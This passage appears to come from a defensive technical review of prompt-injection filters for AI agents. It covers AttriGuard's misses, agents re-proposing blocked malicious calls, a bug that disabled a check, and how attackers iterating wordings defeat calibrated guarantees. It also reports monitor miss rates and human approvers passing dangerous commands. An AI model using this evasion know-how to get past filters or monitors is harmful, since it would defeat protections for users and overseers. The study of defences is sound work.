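AttriGuard can also miss text that persuades the agent without giving it an instruction. Louck and colleagues tested false claims about rival software packages, such as that a competitor had stopped maintaining its product. AttriGuard stopped only 7 of 131 attacks that had worked without it. Rewriting a false claim as a report of what the text says leaves the claim in place.

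### What happens after a block

When AttriGuard blocks a call, it returns an empty result with a warning and an instruction to focus on the user's task. It does not remove the text that caused the call, and Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *ActGuard* that it does not identify that text either. The agent may therefore propose the same malicious call again. If the agent proposed it five times and AttriGuard's errors were independent, a 2% chance of missing the call each time would become about a 10% chance of missing it at least once, and a 4% chance would become about 18%.

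Ahad and colleagues ran each of 14 tasks from start to finish five times. When the outside text contained conflicting instructions, the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The difference is 21.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 4.3 to 42.9. The interval is wide because repeated runs of the same task are not independent. Treating all 70 runs as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval of about 11 to 32 points.

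In those runs, the agent went on to complete the authorised action after 12 of the 13 times AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised one. All nine runs in which AttriGuard blocked an authorised action ended without the result the user had authorised. Without any attack, the agent completed 46 of 70 runs with AttriGuard off and 39 with it on.

Ahad and colleagues also found that, in the version they tested, a block could switch off the next check. If every result in a batch was empty, AttriGuard skipped the repeat run for the next batch of calls. This affected 18 of 168 privileged calls, two of which had the unauthorised effect. A small change to the code restored the check.

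## How much uncertainty is acceptable before acting

How much uncertainty a filter can accept depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. Deleting a line of a newsletter by mistake may be harmless, while deleting "not" from an instruction can make an assistant send a confidential report. AttriGuard blocks a call that fails one rerun, and CausalArmor with a margin of zero rewrites any text that scores higher than the user's request. Neither rule depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

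### The cost rule

Let $p$ be the probability that a segment is harmful, $C_W$ the cost of a wrong removal and $C_M$ the cost of a missed one. Removing the segment has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_W$, because the removal does damage only if the segment is harmless. Leaving it in has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Removal is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_W}{C_W + C_M}$$

If keeping a harmful segment is as bad as deleting a harmless one, the filter should delete a segment when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 0.5. If keeping a harmful segment is 50 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/51, or about 0.02, so the filter should delete a segment even if there is a 97% chance that it is harmless.

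*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) states the general principle for machine learning, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. Doctors use the same rule to find a therapeutic threshold, the probability of disease at which treating and not treating a patient have the same expected value. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews how researchers have estimated this threshold for tuberculosis.

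The medical formula counts only the harm that treatment prevents, and a filter should do the same because deleting a segment does not always stop an attack. If deletion works 60% of the time, it prevents an expected loss of 30 instead of 50, and the threshold rises to 1/31, or about 0.03. If an attacker has repeated the instruction elsewhere and deleting one copy changes nothing, no probability is high enough to justify the deletion.

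The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate, but intuition is a poor substitute. de Rooij and colleagues found that the calculated thresholds for treating tuberculosis of the lungs are around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, while most physicians say they would not treat below 20% to 50%, possibly because clinicians give more weight to harm they cause by treating than to harm they allow by not treating. A filter's operator could have a similar bias, so it is better to write the estimates down. If a user loses ten minutes to a wrong deletion and eight hours of phone calls and forms to a leaked passport number, the ratio of the two harms is 48 to 1.

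### Base rates and p-values

In the cost rule, $p$ is the probability that a segment is harmful, which depends on both the test result and the base rate (the share of all segments that are harmful). A p-value cannot be used as $p$ because it does not account for the base rate.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 segments are harmful, and a test at the 5% level has 90% power. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful segments and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so only 15% of the 585 flagged segments are harmful. The filter would delete 5.5 harmless segments for every harmful one, so acting on the flags is worthwhile only if missing a harmful segment does more than 5.5 times as much harm as deleting a harmless one.

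The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates, with the same power. Each cell gives the share of flagged segments that are harmful, followed by the cost ratio above which acting is worthwhile.

| Share of segments that are harmful | Test flags 5% of harmless segments | Test flags 0.1% of harmless segments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67%, 0.5 | 99%, 0.01 |
| 1% | 15%, 5.5 | 90%, 0.11 |
| 0.1% | 1.8%, 56 | 47%, 1.1 |
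| 0.01% | 0.2%, 556 | 8%, 11 |

Computer security has long faced this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that caught every break-in would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that the person in charge of such a system would quickly learn to ignore all alarms.

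The same calculation applies to automated checks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that screens the agent's actions instead of asking the user to approve each one. According to Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% on real traffic and a miss rate of 17% on real actions that went too far. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, about one in six blocks is justified, and blocking is worthwhile if a miss does at least five times as much harm as a wrong block.

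The 15% figure is optimistic for attribution because a test like the one by Rauba and colleagues flags text for any effect on the answer, and harmless text often has one. If 30% of harmless segments affect the answer and the test detects 90% of those effects, it would flag about 3,020 harmless segments along with the 90 harmful ones. Only 3% of the flagged segments would be harmful.

A result that only just reaches significance is weaker evidence than the average flagged result. Colquhoun (2017) calculated in *The reproducibility of research and the misinterpretation of p-values* that a p-value of exactly 0.05 favours a real effect by odds of only about 3 to 1. With a base rate of 1%, the odds of a real effect were 1 to 99 and become 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. A p-value of 0.001 in a well-powered experiment gives odds of almost 100 to 1, which would raise the probability to about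 50%.

*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) recommended a p-value limit of 0.001 for anyone who wants fewer than 5% of their discoveries to be false. Loiselle and Ramchandra (2015), in *A counterview of 'An investigation of the false discovery rate'*, objected to its assumption that 10% of tested effects are real, but admitted that they did not know the true figure either. If only 1% of segments are harmful and the test has 90% power, about 10% of the segments flagged at the 0.001 level would still be harmless. A filter's operator can estimate the base rate by labelling a random sample of the text that the filter receives.

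### How precise the scores need to be

An operator with labelled examples can set the cutoff directly from the scores. Let $r$ be how many times more common a given score is among harmful segments than among harmless ones, and let $\pi$ be the base rate. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a segment with this score is harmful are $r\pi/(1-\pi)$. The cost rule then becomes

$$r > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_W}{C_M}$$

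With a base rate of 1%, $r$ must exceed 99 if a missed removal and a wrong removal are equally harmful, but only 1.98 if a missed removal is 50 times as harmful. The operator should score the examples with the same number of samples that the filter will use. Both sets of scores then already include the sampling error, so an extra safety margin would count it twice.

This also shows how much a more precise score helps. Suppose harmless segments score 0.10 on average and harmful ones 0.40, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The table uses the best cutoff for each standard deviation and gives the results for 9,900 harmless and 100 harmful segments. A wrong removal counts as a loss of 1, and a missed removal as a loss of 50.

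| Standard deviation | Best cutoff | Wrong removals | Missed removals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.26 | 9 | 0.2 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 416 | 10 | 924 |
| 0.20 | 0.34 | 1,129 | 38 | 3,050 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 1,172 | 57 | 4,035 |

Without a filter, the total loss would be 5,000, so even very noisy scores help a little. If all the variation is sampling error, halving it from 0.20 to 0.10 takes four times as many samples and saves 0.21 units per segment. If each wrong removal wastes ten minutes of a user's time, the extra runs are worthwhile when the resources they use are worth less than about two minutes of that time per segment. Halving the error again to 0.05 takes another fourfold increase in samples and saves only 0.09 units per segment.

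### Act, sample more or fall back

Taking the same number of samples for every segment wastes runs on the obvious cases. In medicine, *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* explains that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. Suppose a further test flags a share $Se$ of harmful segments and passes a share $Sp$ of harmless ones. The formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give for tuberculosis then show when it can change a filter's decision:

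$$\frac{(1-Sp)\,C_W}{(1-Sp)\,C_W + Se\,C_M} \;<\; p \;<\; \frac{Sp\,C_W}{Sp\,C_W + (1-Se)\,C_M}$$

With $Se = 0.90$, $Sp = 0.95$ and a missed removal 50 times as bad as a wrong one, the range runs from 0.1% to 16%. Outside this range, the filter should act at once, leaving the segment alone below 0.1% and deleting it above 16%. At a probability of 20%, for example, the segment would still be more than 2% likely to be harmful after a negative result.

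Within this range, the filter should take more samples if the expected saving outweighs the compute the runs require. On average, the test saves the equivalent of 0.83 wrong removals at a probability of 2%, but only 0.06 at 15%. These figures assume that the new test's errors are independent of errors in the earlier evidence, which is doubtful if both use the same scoring function.

The filter needs a fallback for cases that more samples cannot settle, such as when two segments are tied or two reasonable scoring functions rank them in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey suggest some checks before treating a disagreement between two methods as real: whether both explain the same output, whether they handle missing text in the same way, and how far each score is from one based on a much larger sample. The filter also needs a limit on retesting, because repeated tests produce more false positives.

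When a filter is uncertain about a segment, a milder edit, such as rewriting it instead of deleting it, is often the best response. Suppose rewriting a harmless segment does a tenth of the damage of deleting it, and rewriting a harmful one stops 90% of attacks. With the other harms the same as before, leaving the segment alone does the least expected harm when the probability that it is harmful is below 0.2%. Rewriting is best between 0.2% and 15%, and deletion is best above that.

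If the filter detects signs of an attack but cannot locate it, it can rewrite all the outside text. This is slower than rewriting one segment, but it is needed only when the agent proposes a risky action. Waiting until then also gives the rewriting model more context. Kim and colleagues show the model the user's request and a description of the proposed tool, so that it can tell the attacker's command from the facts. A system that rewrites text as soon as it arrives cannot include that description, because the agent has not yet chosen a tool.

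Asking a person is a weaker fallback than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a test in which one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share stopped to just 89.6%. A filter that asks rarely and shows the suspicious sentence might get better answers, but even early in a session testers approved most of the dangerous commands.

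### What to establish for each intervention

A mistaken highlight does much less damage than a mistaken permanent deletion. If a mistaken irreversible deletion does 25 times as much damage as a reversible one, and a missed removal still does 50 units of damage, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.33. The table applies this reasoning to filters where wrong removals are the main concern.

| Intervention | Score interval | Verified top-K set | Agreement across scoring functions | Measured error rate |
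|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighting text for a person to review | Shown next to the score | Not needed | Not needed, but disagreements shown | Not needed |
| Weakening or rewriting text | Mostly above the cutoff | Needed if the filter always edits the top K | Helpful | How often the edit loses a fact that the task needs |
| Deleting text for one answer and keeping the original | Entirely above the cutoff | Needed if the filter always deletes the top K | Needed | Wrong and missed removals on new cases |
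| Deleting text permanently, or blocking an action that the agent cannot retry | Entirely above the cutoff | Needed if the filter acts on the top K | Needed, with at least one function that scores the harm itself | Upper confidence limits on both error rates, low enough for the costs |

A filter with a fixed cutoff needs the interval, and one that acts on a ranking needs the verified set. For the last two rows, the operator should also check that removing the text prevents the harmful action and that the user has not authorised that action.

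When missed removals are the main concern, the filter should leave a segment alone only if its whole interval lies below the cutoff. Suppose a segment has a score of 0.35, with an interval from 0.25 to 0.45, and the cutoff is 0.40. Because the interval includes the cutoff, a filter meant mainly to stop attacks would edit the segment, while one meant mainly to avoid wrong removals would leave it alone.

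### Calibration on held-out cases

To measure error rates, an operator needs held-out cases, which are labelled examples that nobody used to design the filter. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that the filter wrongly edits fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. If the true rate were 1%, the filter would leave $n$ independent harmless prompts untouched with probability $0.99^n$. This probability first falls below 5% at $n = 299$, so the operator needs 299 harmless cases without an error. With one error the number rises to 473, and with two to 628. (This is a one-sided limit. The two-sided intervals in the AttriGuard section are stricter and would require 368 cases without an error.)

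Each case should be a whole prompt or task, because errors in segments of the same prompt are not independent. Certifying a miss rate below 1% requires another 299 attack cases, and the filter must stop all of them.

This calculation is valid only for one cutoff chosen in advance. An operator who tries 20 cutoffs and keeps one without errors may just have been lucky. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) solves this by testing, for each cutoff, the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the limit. The software calculates a p-value from the number of observed errors, corrects for multiple tests, and returns every cutoff for which the hypothesis is rejected. With 95% confidence, all of these cutoffs meet the limit, so the operator can pick whichever works best.

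With a Bonferroni correction for 20 cutoffs, the operator would need 597 cases without an error. Fixed sequence testing avoids this increase. The software starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and stops at the first failure. Here is an example with 500 harmless prompts and a limit of 1%:

| Cutoff | Prompts wrongly edited | p-value | Result at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.007 | pass |
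| 0.8 | 0 | 0.007 | pass |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.040 | pass |
| 0.6 | 4 | 0.44 | fail, so testing stops |

The operator can use 0.7, the lowest cutoff that passes. With a Bonferroni correction for four tests, only 0.9 and 0.8 would pass. The order of the tests must not depend on the calibration results.

The method can also limit wrong and missed removals at once by using the larger of the two p-values for each cutoff. Sometimes no cutoff passes, and the method returns none. The operator should then use a milder edit or improve the scores. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that such guarantees hold regardless of how good the underlying model is. Poor scores do not invalidate the limit, but they may lead to a cutoff so high that the filter removes almost nothing.

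Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a weaker guarantee that needs fewer cases. Let $\hat R(\lambda)$ be the average loss over $n$ calibration cases at setting $\lambda$, where a higher setting is more cautious and no loss exceeds $B$. The method picks the lowest setting for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

If the loss is 1 for a wrong edit and 0 otherwise, 99 calibration cases without an error are enough for a limit of 1%, because $1/100 = 0.01$. However, the limit applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. The true error rate for this particular filter could still be 3%, since a filter with that rate would make no errors in 99 cases about 5% of the time.

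In one of the paper's tests, software marked tumours in medical images and had to keep the average share of missed tumour pixels below 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%, although some of this variation comes from the limited number of test images. Learn then Test is the better choice for an operator who will calibrate only once.

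Conformal risk control also requires that a more cautious setting never increases the loss in any case. A loss that counts the harmless words a filter deletes meets this condition, but one that measures whether the task succeeds may not. For example, in the instruction "do not send the report today", deleting only "not" is worse than deleting the whole sentence. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each setting with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this may force the filter to do very little.

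Recent work looks for less restrictive conditions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof depends on stability, which roughly means that adding one case does not materially change the chosen setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares the original remedy with one that adjusts only the average loss. Adjusting the average gives a lower estimate of the risk, but the corresponding rule does not correct for a small sample. Learn then Test does not need the original condition.

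### Why attackers break the guarantee

All of these methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Learn then Test requires independent cases from the same population. The theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires exchangeability, which means the new case was equally likely to appear anywhere among the calibration cases. An attacker who studies the filter and writes a prompt to get past it violates both assumptions.

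Suppose a filter misses 1% of the attacks in its calibration set. An attacker who finds one wording that works can send it to every user, and the miss rate for that attack is close to 100%. If each new wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the attacker has a 39% chance of finding one that works within 50 attempts and an 87% chance within 200. The automated attacker in the AttriGuard tests could revise its text up to 200 times.

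The methods can handle some kinds of change. If an operator knows that bank emails will rise from 10% to 30% of all traffic, the software can give them more weight in the calibration. For unknown changes, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a limit that adds up the differences between the new case and every calibration case, but it is very loose. With 99 calibration cases and a difference of 0.01 for each, the limit rises from 1% to 100%. If all the calibration cases come from one population, a simpler argument gives 2%, because a difference of 0.01 can raise the probability of any error by at most one percentage point. Neither limit helps against an attacker whose prompts look nothing like the calibration cases.

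The software can also prepare for a known set of attacks, for example by trying 50 rewordings of each calibration attack and counting a miss if any gets through. The guarantee then covers attackers who choose among those rewordings, but not attackers who write a new one.

A limit on wrong removals is more robust, since people who send harmless email are not trying to trigger the filter. But an attacker may want harmless text deleted, such as a security warning or a competitor's offer. Sarpong and Commey describe attacks on gradient-based scores in which a tiny change to the input drastically changes the scores but barely affects the model's output. An attacker could try to use such a change to hide a harmful sentence or raise the score of a harmless one.

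A certified error rate is useful for ordinary traffic. For attacks, the operator should measure the error rate against the strongest attacker they can test, and report it with the number of attempts allowed. The operator should also recalibrate regularly and label a random sample of the text that the filter leaves alone, because missed attacks will never appear in the data if people review only flagged text.

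### Reporting standards

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. One item is to report the approximation error, number of samples, random seeds, variance estimates and, where feasible, evidence that the scores have converged. They set no maximum for any of these. One worked example reports a numerical error below 1%, but only to illustrate what a report could include. They say the research community has not ratified the checklist as a standard.

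The checklist calls for at least one measure of how faithfully the scores reflect the model and one of how stable they are, but not for how often an action based on the scores is wrong. A useful report from a filter's operator would add the harm from a wrong removal and from a missed one, the rate of each error with its confidence limits, the base rate, and the cutoff. One numerical limit for all filters would make little sense, because an error rate that is acceptable for highlighting text could be disastrous for blocking payments.

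### When delay is dangerous

The best argument for acting on weak evidence comes from medicine. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. De Rooij and colleagues describe a study of hypothetical patients with HIV in which doctors' choices implied a treatment threshold of 79.6% for stable hospital patients and 3.4% for unstable ones. An assistant about to publish a password is a similar emergency, because nobody can make the password secret again.

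A filter can usually hold an action, such as a payment, while it collects more evidence. A doctor has less freedom to wait for a test result because the disease progresses in the meantime. Delay is more dangerous when the agent is responding to an emergency, such as a break-in on a company's network. Blocking a harmless action by mistake could then do as much damage as missing a harmful one, which would move the threshold back towards 0.5.

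Acting on weak evidence also does harm that the simple rule leaves out. With a base rate of 1%, the threshold falls below the base rate if a missed removal does more than 99 times the damage of a wrong one. The filter would then have to delete every segment it had no evidence about, which could leave an assistant with no emails when it is asked to summarise an inbox. The rule assumes that each wrong removal does the same damage, which is no longer true when the filter removes most of the prompt. Frequent mistakes may also lead users to switch the filter off. Doctors similarly want near certainty before they start a very toxic treatment such as chemotherapy.

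Weak evidence is a much better reason to pause than to delete. If a wrong block does 100 times as much harm as holding an action for a few seconds, and a missed attack does 50 times as much harm as a wrong block, a pause is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.02%, provided the checks during the pause would catch the attack.
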